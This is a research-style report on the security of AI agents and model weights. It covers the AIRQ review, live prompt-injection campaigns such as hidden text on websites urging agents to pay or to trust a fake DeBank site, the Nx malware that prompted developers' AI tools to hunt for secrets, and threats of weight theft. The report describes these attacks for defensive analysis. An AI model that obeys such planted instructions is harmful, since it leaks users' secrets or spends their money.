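Laboratory tests of hijacking mostly measure the middle column. A model with a near-perfect score on these tests could still have run on AgentCore with a role that gave it access to other agents' memories, or with an extension that accepted forged clicks. Deployers who choose an agent by its model's injection score therefore overlook much of what went wrong in these cases.

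Excessive permissions caused the most damage on AgentCore. The agent in Zenity's test needed to answer questions and make web requests, but its credentials also gave it access to the conversations of unrelated agents. Coding agents have a milder form of this problem because a developer's account can usually do far more than fixing one error requires. These permissions came with the product or its normal use, so users were exposed without making an unusual choice. Claude's "Act without asking" mode is different because users turn it on themselves.

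Weak isolation let an attacker with a foothold in one place reach another. On AgentCore, there was a barrier between agents, but the credentials let an attacker bypass it. In Chrome, one extension could operate another. A coding agent that works directly on a developer's machine may have no barrier between a fake error report and the developer's files. Testing an agent on its own can easily miss this kind of flaw, because the problem lies in what surrounds the agent.

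Trust in outside content caused EchoLeak and agentjacking, and it is the hardest of these causes to remove. In the agentjacking tests, agents ignored a warning about untrusted data, which suggests that telling the model to be careful isn't enough. Problems with permissions and isolation are easier to fix. AWS, for example, narrowed its default role without making any model better at recognising an attack.

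### The AIRQ review and its 11%

Single demonstrations can't show how common such weaknesses are, so a review of 100 products attracted a good deal of attention in June 2026. In that review, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (AIRQ), Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) concluded that only 11% of the agents they scored were both capable and well defended.

No agent in the AIRQ review received a hostile document. The project's home page, Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, states that AIRQ is "Not a penetration test or hands-on security audit". The press nevertheless reported the review as a test that 89 agents had failed. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) called it a "new independent assessment", and Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) said in its headline that only 11% had survived "a Single Hostile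 Document".

The reviewers used a series of AI programs to collect public vendor documentation, vulnerability records and published research, and to compute the agents' scores from them. Human operators checked the results that the programs flagged, and they approved the final list. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, which sets out the method, repeating the process gives very similar but not always identical scores. The method considers only default settings, so an agent gets no credit for a safeguard that the customer has to switch on.

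The reviewers scored each agent from 1 to 10 for attack surface (how easily someone could compromise it) and from 0 to 15 for defence controls. They then sorted the agents into four groups, with cut-offs at 5 for attack surface and 7 for defences.

| Group | Attack surface | Defences | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortified Leaders | 5 or more | 7 or more | 11% |
| Tight Operators | Under 5 | 7 or more | 33% |
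| Exposed Giants | 5 or more | Under 7 | 40% |
| Humble Providers | Under 5 | Under 7 | 16% |

The 11% figure covers only agents with both a large attack surface and adequate defences. Another 33% had adequate defences and a smaller attack surface, which should make them safer. So 44% of the agents met the review's standard for defences, four times the share in the headlines.

A low defence score can also mean that evidence was missing. The method caps the credit for each safeguard according to how well outsiders can verify it, and gives full marks only for public evidence such as published tests or inspectable code. The researchers found that 83% of the defence credits they assigned had no such public backing. The cap sensibly keeps vendors from earning points with unsupported claims, but a closed product with strong defences can score below an open one with weaker defences as a result.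 Published vulnerabilities also raise an agent's attack surface score, so a product that researchers have examined closely can look worse than one they have ignored. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge this and advise readers to treat a product with a clean record as unexamined.

AIRQ also combines its measurements into a single score:

AIRQ score = *B* × (*A* × *D* / 7 + 5) / (*A* + 5)

*A* is attack surface, *D* is defences, and *B* is "blast radius", the damage a compromised agent could do, on a scale from 1 to 10. When *D* is 7, meaning passable defences, the fraction equals 1 and the score equals *B*. An agent with these defences and enough access to do great damage (*B* = 8) therefore scores 8, which the method's guide labels "minimal risk", while one with the same defences and little access (*B* = 3) scores 3 and is labelled "high risk". Adversa AI designed the score to reward useful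 capability that has matching defences. That may suit a buyer comparing products, but the labels are close to the opposite of what most people mean by risk. This doesn't affect the 11%, which comes from the group cut-offs.

Neelou and colleagues also report that whether an agent executes tools explains 76% of the variation in blast radius. A strong relationship was likely from the start, because the ability to run code makes up a fifth of the blast radius score and access to files and networks makes up another 35%. Their claim that one hostile document could compromise almost any agent is inferred from the agents' designs. They checked whether agents had Willison's three dangerous capabilities, without counting defences that might stop an attack.

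Adversa AI, an agent security company, leads the project, and all three named authors list it among their affiliations. People from NIST, Cisco, CrowdStrike and several industry groups also contributed. Outside contributors and a published method make the review easier to check, but calling it "independent" overstates its independence, because Adversa sells protection for the products it scores.

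AIRQ is a useful inventory of the safeguards that vendors document and ship by default. It is weaker evidence of how agents hold up under attack, because it resembles the compliance checks on which military networks scored well while red teams were still getting in. It can overstate an agent's security if a documented safeguard fails, or understate it if an undocumented one works. Neelou and colleagues also found that the confirmed real-world compromises were concentrated in connectors, software packages and the platforms beneath agents, while attacks that went from planted text to harmful action came mostly from laboratories and red teams.

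## Attacks on agents by criminals and other real attackers

Attackers have planted instructions for AI agents on live websites, and in 2025 one attacker used the AI tools on more than 200 developers' computers to look for files worth stealing. The documented losses are small, considering how often agents fail in tests.

Reports of attacks on agents tend not to distinguish between four events: someone plants an instruction, an agent reads it, the agent obeys it, and somebody suffers a loss. An instruction on a page that no agent visits harms nobody, and an agent that reads an instruction may ignore it. Most of the public evidence shows only that someone planted an instruction.

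### Websites that ask agents for money

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler published *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which describes two campaigns on live websites. The first used a site that posed as documentation for a software library. The site contained instructions, invisible to human visitors, for agents to buy a $3 developer licence by card or in the cryptocurrency ether. Ten code repositories from the same attacker linked to similar sites.

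The available evidence doesn't show whether anyone's agent ever paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site asked for, and Zscaler suggests that they came from earlier attacks. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size could have come from a person. The card payments went through the payment company Stripe, whose records are private.

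Zscaler then built its own agent, with a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models. Four of them made the payment: two of Meta's Llama models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also been the easiest model to hijack in the 2026 competition. The test shows that the site could have worked on a carelessly configured agent that happened to visit it. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", although the test used Zscaler's own agent and no real money.

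The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The attackers used hidden text to instruct models to treat the fake site as the official one, so an assistant might send its user there. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when they were also shown the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. Zscaler again found no victims.

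The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident database that includes an entry on these findings. The entry, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), states that the campaigns resulted in "financial losses", which Zscaler did not document. The entry is labelled as AI-generated, and the OECD does not present it as its official view, but a researcher counting harmful incidents from the database could easily include it.

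### Injection tools for sale

Criminals can also buy tools for hijacking agents. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 post from a company that sells email security, describes advertisements for such tools on closed criminal forums. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. The tools generated emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing instructions for agents, such as to send out spreadsheets or upload financial data. Buyers would not have to devise an attack themselves. The calendar tool used the same route that researchers had demonstrated on Gemini in 2025.

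An advertisement doesn't show that the product works or that anyone has bought it. Proofpoint called the methods experimental and doubted that an agent would even read the instruction in one of the sample PDFs. Underhill (2026) also notes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that Proofpoint had not established that attackers were using the methods widely.

Proofpoint does give one example from a live site, where Unit 42 found a scam page with hidden text meant to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Proofpoint doesn't say whether the reviewer did.

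### How many instructions are on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) contains the most detailed public count of planted instructions. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 known phrases and checked the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two other sources, which scan for internet-connected computers, brought the total to 15,387.

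Few of these instructions look like the work of thieves. Some have more than one purpose, so the categories overlap.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
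| Steal data | 13 |

A count of planted instructions greatly overstates the number of criminal attacks. Website operators had written about four-fifths of the instructions in the main sample themselves, often to keep AI crawlers from using their content. Of the pages that the researchers could find in an archive from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then. However, the disruptive group includes 157 attempts to make an AI run commands, some of which would delete files or databases.

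Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models, using four page formats. The models complied in 81 of the 5,200 attempts, or 1.6%. Small models were the most vulnerable, complying 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, while closed models such as GPT complied 0.6% of the time. Some low rates are misleading because long pages exceeded what a model could process, so it failed before giving a usable answer. The models also had no tools and only had to summarise a page. An agent that can make payments and the people attacking it might both behave differently.

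The count probably also misses the most capable attackers. It relied on known, mostly English phrases and left out most pages behind a login. A criminal could also show the planted text only to AI agents and an innocent page to everyone else.

Google's security staff found much the same mixture when they scanned an archive of the public web: pranks, attempts to promote businesses, attempts to keep AI away, and a small number of instructions aimed at stealing data. They did not see significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the increase could be a few dozen or several thousand.

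Researchers at the security company Forcepoint also found hidden instructions on live sites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that they see templates shared across several domains as a sign of "organized tooling". That is possible, but shared wording is weak evidence of organised crime, because in the larger count 54 templates accounted for 95% of all instructions, including many that site owners had planted to protect their content. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

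SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports a much higher figure from the security company Check Point, whose detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed. This figure is more relevant to deployers because it covers text on its way to a model rather than text on a website. But a detection can be a blocked attack, a company testing its own agent, or a false alarm. False alarms are common in this work. More than half of the web matches that Khodayari and colleagues checked in their main sample were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

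### The tampered Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, an intruder altered the public source code of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that programmers add to their editing software. The intruder added instructions for the assistant to wipe the user's computer and delete cloud resources. AWS then shipped the altered code to users in an official release. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to an access token whose inappropriately broad permissions let the intruder change the code.

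The attack failed because the malicious code contained a syntax error and never ran, so no assistant received the instruction that had reached users' computers. AWS concluded that the code had changed nothing in customers' environments.

The intruder told reporters that the failure was deliberate. In 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the intruder claims that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater" and that they had enough access to do much more damage. AWS's finding is consistent with either a deliberate or an accidental error. The claim about access is plausible, since anyone who could ship a broken instruction to users could presumably have shipped a working one.

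AWS first disclosed the tampering on the evening of 23 July, after 404 Media had reported it that morning. According to SC Media, AWS's notice described the code change as "attempted". By 25 July, AWS had updated the notice, which now acknowledges that the malicious code was distributed with the extension. McLaughlin wrote in The Information that AWS "failed the test" if the intruder wanted to see whether Amazon would admit what had happened.

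### The Nx packages and developers' AI tools

The best evidence of agents obeying a real attacker comes from an attack on Nx, a set of programming tools with about six million installations a week. The attacker exploited a command injection flaw in the project's automated workflows and stole the token its makers used to publish new versions. *S1ngularity*, the makers' own account, written by Strumpflohner, reports that the attacker published malicious versions on 26 August 2025, which were available for four hours. These versions searched any computer that installed them for secrets and published what they found on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. They also tried to use any AI tools on the computer, such as Claude or Gemini, to help with the search.

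Malware already running on the computer hijacked the AI tool by starting it and giving it a request as if the developer had typed it. The hijacking involved no web page or email. The attacker therefore needed control of the computer before hijacking the agent, whereas in the "agentjacking" demonstrations the attacker gained that control by hijacking the agent.

*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, follows the AI part of the attack from start to finish. Wiz collected data on more than 1,000 of the 1,700 or so users whose secrets had leaked, a sample it considers representative. About half of these users had at least one of the AI tools that the malware looked for. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but its default restriction to the current project's folder stopped almost another quarter of its searches. Other attempts failed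 because the tool was badly configured or the account had run out of credit. Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

The AI tools led to data theft in fewer than a quarter of cases. Wiz counted over 20,000 stolen files from 225 users, but these contained fewer than 100 different working secrets, such as keys for cloud and AI services. Wiz saw no cryptocurrency theft, although one version of the request asked for files related to digital wallets.

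The ordinary malware did far more damage. More than 2,000 verified secrets leaked in the first phase of the attack, mostly because the malware collected them directly. The attacker then used stolen GitHub tokens to make public over 6,700 private code repositories belonging to at least 480 accounts. Nearly all of this would have happened even if none of the victims had used an AI tool. Wiz and Strumpflohner give no figure for money lost.

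### Why there are so few documented losses

Nx is the only one of these cases in which agents are known to have obeyed an attacker outside a test.

| Case | Instruction planted | Victim's agent read it | Agent obeyed | Documented loss through the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites asking for payment | Yes | Unknown | Only in Zscaler's test | None |
| Fake DeBank site | Yes | Unknown | Only in Zscaler's test | None |
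| Criminals' tools | Samples and advertisements | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Amazon Q | Yes, and shipped to users | No | No | None, according to AWS |
| Nx | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Fewer than 100 working secrets |

Much of the gap probably exists because criminals have easier ways to attack. Proofpoint speculates that they have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Google argues similarly and adds that hijacked AI systems often could not carry out malicious actions reliably. Both are informed guesses, but the Nx attack supports them, since its ordinary malware collected over 20 times as many secrets as its AI searches. This explanation could soon stop holding. Google expects more attacks as agents become more valuable targets and automation makes attacking them cheaper, and a $150 subscription lowers the cost further.

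Defences have helped too. Refusals and folder restrictions stopped many of the Nx searches, and 22 of the 26 models in Zscaler's test did not pay. But most of these attacks were crude. Skilled participants hijacked every model in the public competitions, so a model's resistance to the instructions now on the web is weak evidence that it would resist a determined criminal.

Another possible explanation, that few agents are worth attacking, is harder to assess. It doesn't fit programmers well, because half of the Nx victims in Wiz's sample already had an AI tool on a computer that held valuable secrets. It is more plausible for payments, because a site that asks for $3 earns nothing from agents that cannot spend money. Nobody has published a count of the agents that can.

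Some losses may also have gone unnoticed or unreported. Wiz notified more than 50 major organisations affected by the Nx attack, and the vast majority had not known about it, even though the stolen data was public. Operators in weapon tests also missed intruders, and a hijacked agent may be harder to spot because it acts through its user's account. Victims are more likely to notice missing money than copied data, though a $3 charge could easily pass as a normal business expense. So the lack of reports is better evidence against large thefts of money than against quiet thefts of data.

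Companies that run models and agent platforms could help settle the question by publishing figures like Wiz's for agents in ordinary use. They would need to report how many attacks reach agents, how many of those the agents obey, and what those agents have permission to do. If criminals prefer cheaper methods, few serious attacks will reach agents. If defences are working, many attacks will reach agents but the agents will obey few. If too few agents have valuable permissions, some agents will obey, but their permissions will give attackers nothing worth taking.

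To test for hidden losses, investigators would have to examine the logs of randomly chosen agents, including agents at companies that have reported no problem. They would then have to trace any suspicious action back to the text that caused it, because a hijacking and a purchase that the user wanted look the same in a payment log. For the sites that Zscaler found, Stripe's records could show whether anyone paid the $3, and the buyers' agent logs could show whether a person or an agent decided to pay.

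## Theft of model weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of AI risks by an international group of experts, says that no theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Two strong models had leaked before then. In 2026 outsiders got into some of Anthropic's business systems and a recording device was found in an OpenAI conference room, but neither company reported losing weights. Weight theft has the fewest documented cases of the three threats to deployed agents, but it could be the hardest to undo.

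### What a thief would gain

Weights are worth stealing because they contain the result of nearly all the work that goes into a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid these costs and need only the model's architecture, which is the design that the weights fit into, and computers to run the copy. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might be able to work it out from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so a dollar would have bought roughly 150,000 words.

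The copy would also be outside the developer's control. Filters that check requests and answers often run separately from the model, so a copy made from the weights alone would run without them. Developers also train the model itself to refuse certain requests, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that an adversary with the weights could remove these safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. The developer would have no record of what people asked the copy to do and could not block users by closing their accounts.

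An incident in April 2026 shows how theft of model weights differs from unauthorised use. A handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release. Fortune (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity went any further. This was a serious failure of access control, but the group was using a hosted model, so revoking its access would end the problem. If the group had copied the weights, revoking its access would not have affected the copy.

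### Where the weights are kept

Hijacking a customer's agent normally doesn't help an attacker reach the weights, because the agent only exchanges text with a model hosted elsewhere. None of the researchers' demonstrations on commercial agents yielded weights. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes prompt injection only when the prompt causes a computer to run code.

Hijacking an agent that works inside an AI developer endangers the model weights if the agent has permission to read them, just as taking over the account of an employee with that permission would. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that training a large model takes many teams, "which results in many people with access to the model weights". Coding agents often run with all the privileges of the person using them, so limiting which staff can reach the weights also limits which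 agents can.

Weights aren't always kept in data centres. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes still store them on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects this to become less common. Some customers also run a model on their own premises, so the developer has to rely on the customer's security as well as its own.

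A model stored on a device or in a vehicle is even more exposed, because an attacker may capture the hardware. Encryption and tamper-resistant chips can make the weights harder to extract, but the attacker may have unlimited time with the machine, without guards or network monitoring. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that new hardware-enforced protection could allow the use of AI in highly sensitive national security settings where existing protected areas of a processor are not secure enough. This is a research proposal, so it doesn't show that weights on captured equipment would be safe today.

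Larger models are somewhat harder to steal. RAND estimated that frontier models, the most capable of their time, already took up terabytes in 2024. One red team downloaded 100 gigabytes from a weapon system, which would be only a small part of a frontier model but could be enough to hold a smaller model built for a vehicle.

### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of how well a developer protects its weights usually start from RAND's report, which sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defines a security level (SL) for each. A system at a given level should probably stop attackers of that class and all weaker ones.

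| Level | Attacks it should probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attacks | Individual professionals, and capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
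| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, when they badly want a particular model |

SL1 consists mostly of ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and access logs. At SL2, a developer keeps the weights only on servers, logs all sensitive interactions with them and has outsiders review its security. RAND warns that SL2 does not address insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

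SL3 addresses insider threats. Authorised staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the developer reduces the number of people with access. The developer must also hire an elite outside red team, give it the system's design and code, and let it test what an insider could do. RAND recommends two independent layers of security because an attacker may already have got through one.

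RAND's SL4 adds a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. This can work because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights. If the hardware let out at most one megabyte a second, enough for more than 100,000 words of answers, a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to leave, even if nothing else used the connection. The limit gives the developer more time to notice a theft, though it doesn't make theft impossible.

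The levels are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 attack methods, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods, though not necessarily against AI companies. The experts estimated the chance that a single operation using each method would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. They agreed much more about weaker attackers than about states, so SL3 has a firmer basis than SL4 or SL5.

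RAND describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The military networks that scored well on compliance but badly against red teams support this caution. A developer could put every SL3 measure in place and still be at SL2 if it implemented some badly. The only direct way to find out would be to have a red team try to steal the weights, using the skills of the attackers SL3 is meant to stop.

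Work on the highest level is at an early stage. A first version of a detailed standard, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026. It assumes opponents whose expertise is "years ahead of the public state of the art". It also says that AI developers need security standards that suit their data centres and preserve productivity. The concern about productivity is reasonable because researchers will look for ways around rules that stop them from working.

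### Where developers stand

Outsiders know little about the security level that any leading developer has reached, which the speaker in the FAR.AI talk says is "not publicly stated anywhere". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, security varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers, but this assessment does not rank companies. Developers have good reasons to keep the details of their defences private, but they could publish the overall result of an independent test attack without describing how the attack worked.

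The Safety Report finds that some developers publicly commit to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment about security. Under RAND's definitions, this protection corresponds to SL3. It does not cover the intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop, so a company can keep its commitment and still lose its weights to a determined state.

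Conditional or vague wording can also weaken a commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates developers' written safety policies, quotes one that promises measures based on RAND's report only "if and when we observe evidence" that the company's models have become dangerous. These measures would make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. The reviewers gave the policy no credit for measurable security thresholds because it contained none, and without them nobody could establish whether the company had kept its promise.

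Waiting for evidence of danger is also risky because some defences are slow to build. The Safety Report estimates that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. If a company starts this work only after its model has become dangerous, the model could be a tempting target for years before the defences are ready.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper recommends verifying the identity of everyone with access, separating and hardening the computers involved, and processing weights in encrypted form. A dedicated team continuously supervises who can access each part of the model infrastructure, and looks for unusual behaviour and access it can remove. The paper considers the fully trained weights the most likely immediate target. These measures are sensible and several match RAND's, but the paper doesn't report how they performed under attack.

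### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

RAND counted at least one leading model that had leaked irretrievably by 2024, and considered a second case debatable. The clearer case is Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023, shortly after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that a model with performance close to GPT-4's had leaked, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

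These leaks don't necessarily contradict the Safety Report's statement that there had been no confirmed weight theft. In both cases the developer had already given copies to people outside the company, and somebody passed one on. That is a breach of trust and possibly of contract, but it differs from breaking into a developer's data centre. Still, as with a theft, neither Meta nor Mistral could get every copy back. A developer's own security cannot stop a recipient from sharing the file.

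### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

Cathedral is a security startup founded in 2026 by four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). In October 2026, months after its founding, it disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in ordinary vendor software that Anthropic used for work such as sales and human resources. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents reached salary information, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

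Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it involved a limited set of systems. The company said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude, though it had reached some business contact details and basic account records. A spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) said Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic had shut off the access the same day. The company also said Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

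The two companies disagree about whether the test was proper and what it means. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Washington Post, gives both accounts. In its draft report, Cathedral described the findings as a wake-up call, because weaknesses in ordinary business software were enough to endanger a very advanced organisation. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders who report flaws), and had not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

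Cathedral and Anthropic both have an interest in their own version of events. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the government, and investors value it at $1.4 billion. Anthropic's customers need to trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report at The Washington Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that connections to outside software are difficult for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better.

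The intrusion is the closest case here to the red-team attacks on weapon systems, since outsiders attacked a real organisation and got further than it would have liked. Anthropic also did better than many of the weapon crews, who never noticed their attackers. But the intrusion is weak evidence about how secure the weights were. Cathedral's published findings concern business software, and Anthropic ended the access quickly, so nobody learned how far a more patient attacker could have gone. Attackers can also do some damage without stealing weights, because internal messages about advanced models can be valuable.

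### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October, and prosecutors accuse him of planting the device. OpenAI dismissed him. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

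Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Wall Street Journal. The charge doesn't mention weights, and the complaint doesn't state what he might have wanted to do with a recording. On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports the defence's claim that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume the investigation was complete. The trial is set for 20 January, according to Ana Maria Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

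RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers the loss of knowledge about how to build a model. It notes that some technical insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, whereas weights have to leave as a very large file. This sequel therefore has its own five levels and a list of 44 attack methods. A microphone can pick up such insights but cannot copy terabytes of weights. If the accusation against Alfozan is true, it is evidence that an insider sought information at a leading developer, not that he tried to steal weights. SL3 is meant to stop that kind of insider threat.

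### Whether a theft could have stayed secret

The absence of a confirmed theft is stronger evidence against theft by some attackers than by others. A person who posts weights online reveals the leak at once, as happened with LLaMA. A criminal who sells copies widely risks discovery, because a buyer may talk or a researcher may recognise the model. A state that wants the model for its own use has good reason to keep the theft secret, and nothing goes missing because the developer still has its original.

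Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew about never became public. RAND adds that the most advanced intruders usually go undetected for years. Their victims have included US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. The lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model, although these findings do not show that one has.

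Developers could improve the public evidence on theft by having outside investigators look for signs of past intrusion around their weights and by publishing the conclusion. RAND's SL3 already includes frequent checks of this kind. A clean result would be only as reliable as the logs, since investigators can't find a transfer that the system never recorded.

### Distillation

A competitor can also imitate a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, someone asks a model many questions and trains another model on its answers. For example, a company could collect a hosted model's solutions to 100,000 programming problems and train its own model on them. The new model might become nearly as good at programming while gaining little of the original's ability to answer medical questions.

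Weight theft copies the model exactly, including abilities that no one has yet prompted it to use. Distillation trains a different model on the original's answers, and the result resembles the original in the areas the questions covered. Distillation also requires a model to train and the computers to train it, whereas stolen weights are already trained.

Distillation and weight theft also call for different defences. Distillation goes through the same connection that customers use, so the developer can see the questions and may notice an account that asks far more than a normal customer. RAND's SL3 includes a limit on how many answers anyone can get with the same credentials. Such limits don't stop a thief from copying the weights from a server, and locking the data centre doesn't stop a customer from saving the model's answers.

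RAND nevertheless lists distillation as an attack method, because its report covers mimicry of weights as well as copying. Most of its experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific methods such as distillation was very uncertain. Distillation and theft can do similar harm, since a developer cannot monitor or recall a distilled model or a stolen one. But an accusation of distillation is not evidence that a developer's security failed, and a count of weight thefts should exclude such accusations.

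### How much theft adds when open models exist

Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so a criminal may have little reason to steal a closed one. RAND accepts the simplest form of this argument, writing that once a developer has released a model's weights to everyone, securing particular copies no longer has any value.

The argument is weaker when the closed model is better than anything available for download. According to the Safety Report, closed models are on average more capable than open ones. A stolen model would pose risks similar to those of an open-weight model, potentially without any of the precautions that accompany a deliberate release. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it and decide not to release it. Theft bypasses that decision, and the thief doesn't have a developer's reputation, customers or legal duties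 to consider.

The extra danger from a stolen model depends on how far it is ahead of open models and for how long. Suppose open models catch up with a closed model nine months after its launch. A thief who steals a copy on launch day has nine months with abilities that others cannot download, while one who steals it eight months after launch has only one month. Theft before launch could give a longer lead, and it would matter most for a model that the developer had decided was too dangerous to release.

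## Why developers think their systems are secure

Many weapon program officials GAO interviewed believed their systems were secure because of lists of security controls, not test results. Makers of AI agents similarly describe safeguards far more often than they publish the results of attacks. But OpenAI has said that hijacking may never be fully preventable, so overconfidence can't be the only reason insecure agents reach the market.

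### What weapon officials told GAO

When GAO carried out its audit between July 2017 and October 2018, testers had already spent years taking control of weapons with basic tools. Many of the program officials it met still indicated that their systems were secure, including some whose programs had never had a cybersecurity assessment. A few of the Pentagon's untested systems were too early in development to be assessed, while others had entered service before the department emphasised such tests. In some cases, officials worried that a test would interfere with operations.

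Officials from one defence agency expressed confidence in the security of their systems but had no test results to support it. Instead, they gave GAO's auditors a list of the controls they had put in place. Such a list shows that an office has worked on security, but not that the controls would stop an attacker. Other Pentagon officials told GAO that controls are necessary but not sufficient, and that the results of trial attacks are better evidence than compliance documents.

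Several program officials thought weapons were more secure than other systems, noting that weapons typically had no direct connection to the internet. This makes a remote attack harder, but a weapon also takes in signals through its radio and radar receivers, and it may exchange data with other systems that an attacker can reach more easily. Outside experts and some test officials said that programs had generally not understood all the ways information flows in and out of their weapons, although this might be improving. Defence officials said that program offices may not even know which industrial control systems their weapons contain.

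We can't tell from these interviews how common overconfidence was, because GAO spoke to only nine program offices and did not count the confident officials. "Many" could mean people from four offices or from all nine. Because GAO gave no names, readers also can't check whether a confident official's own weapon had failed. Some officials may have been right because their programs had repaired the flaws, but they were probably not all right, since testers found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the programs they tested.

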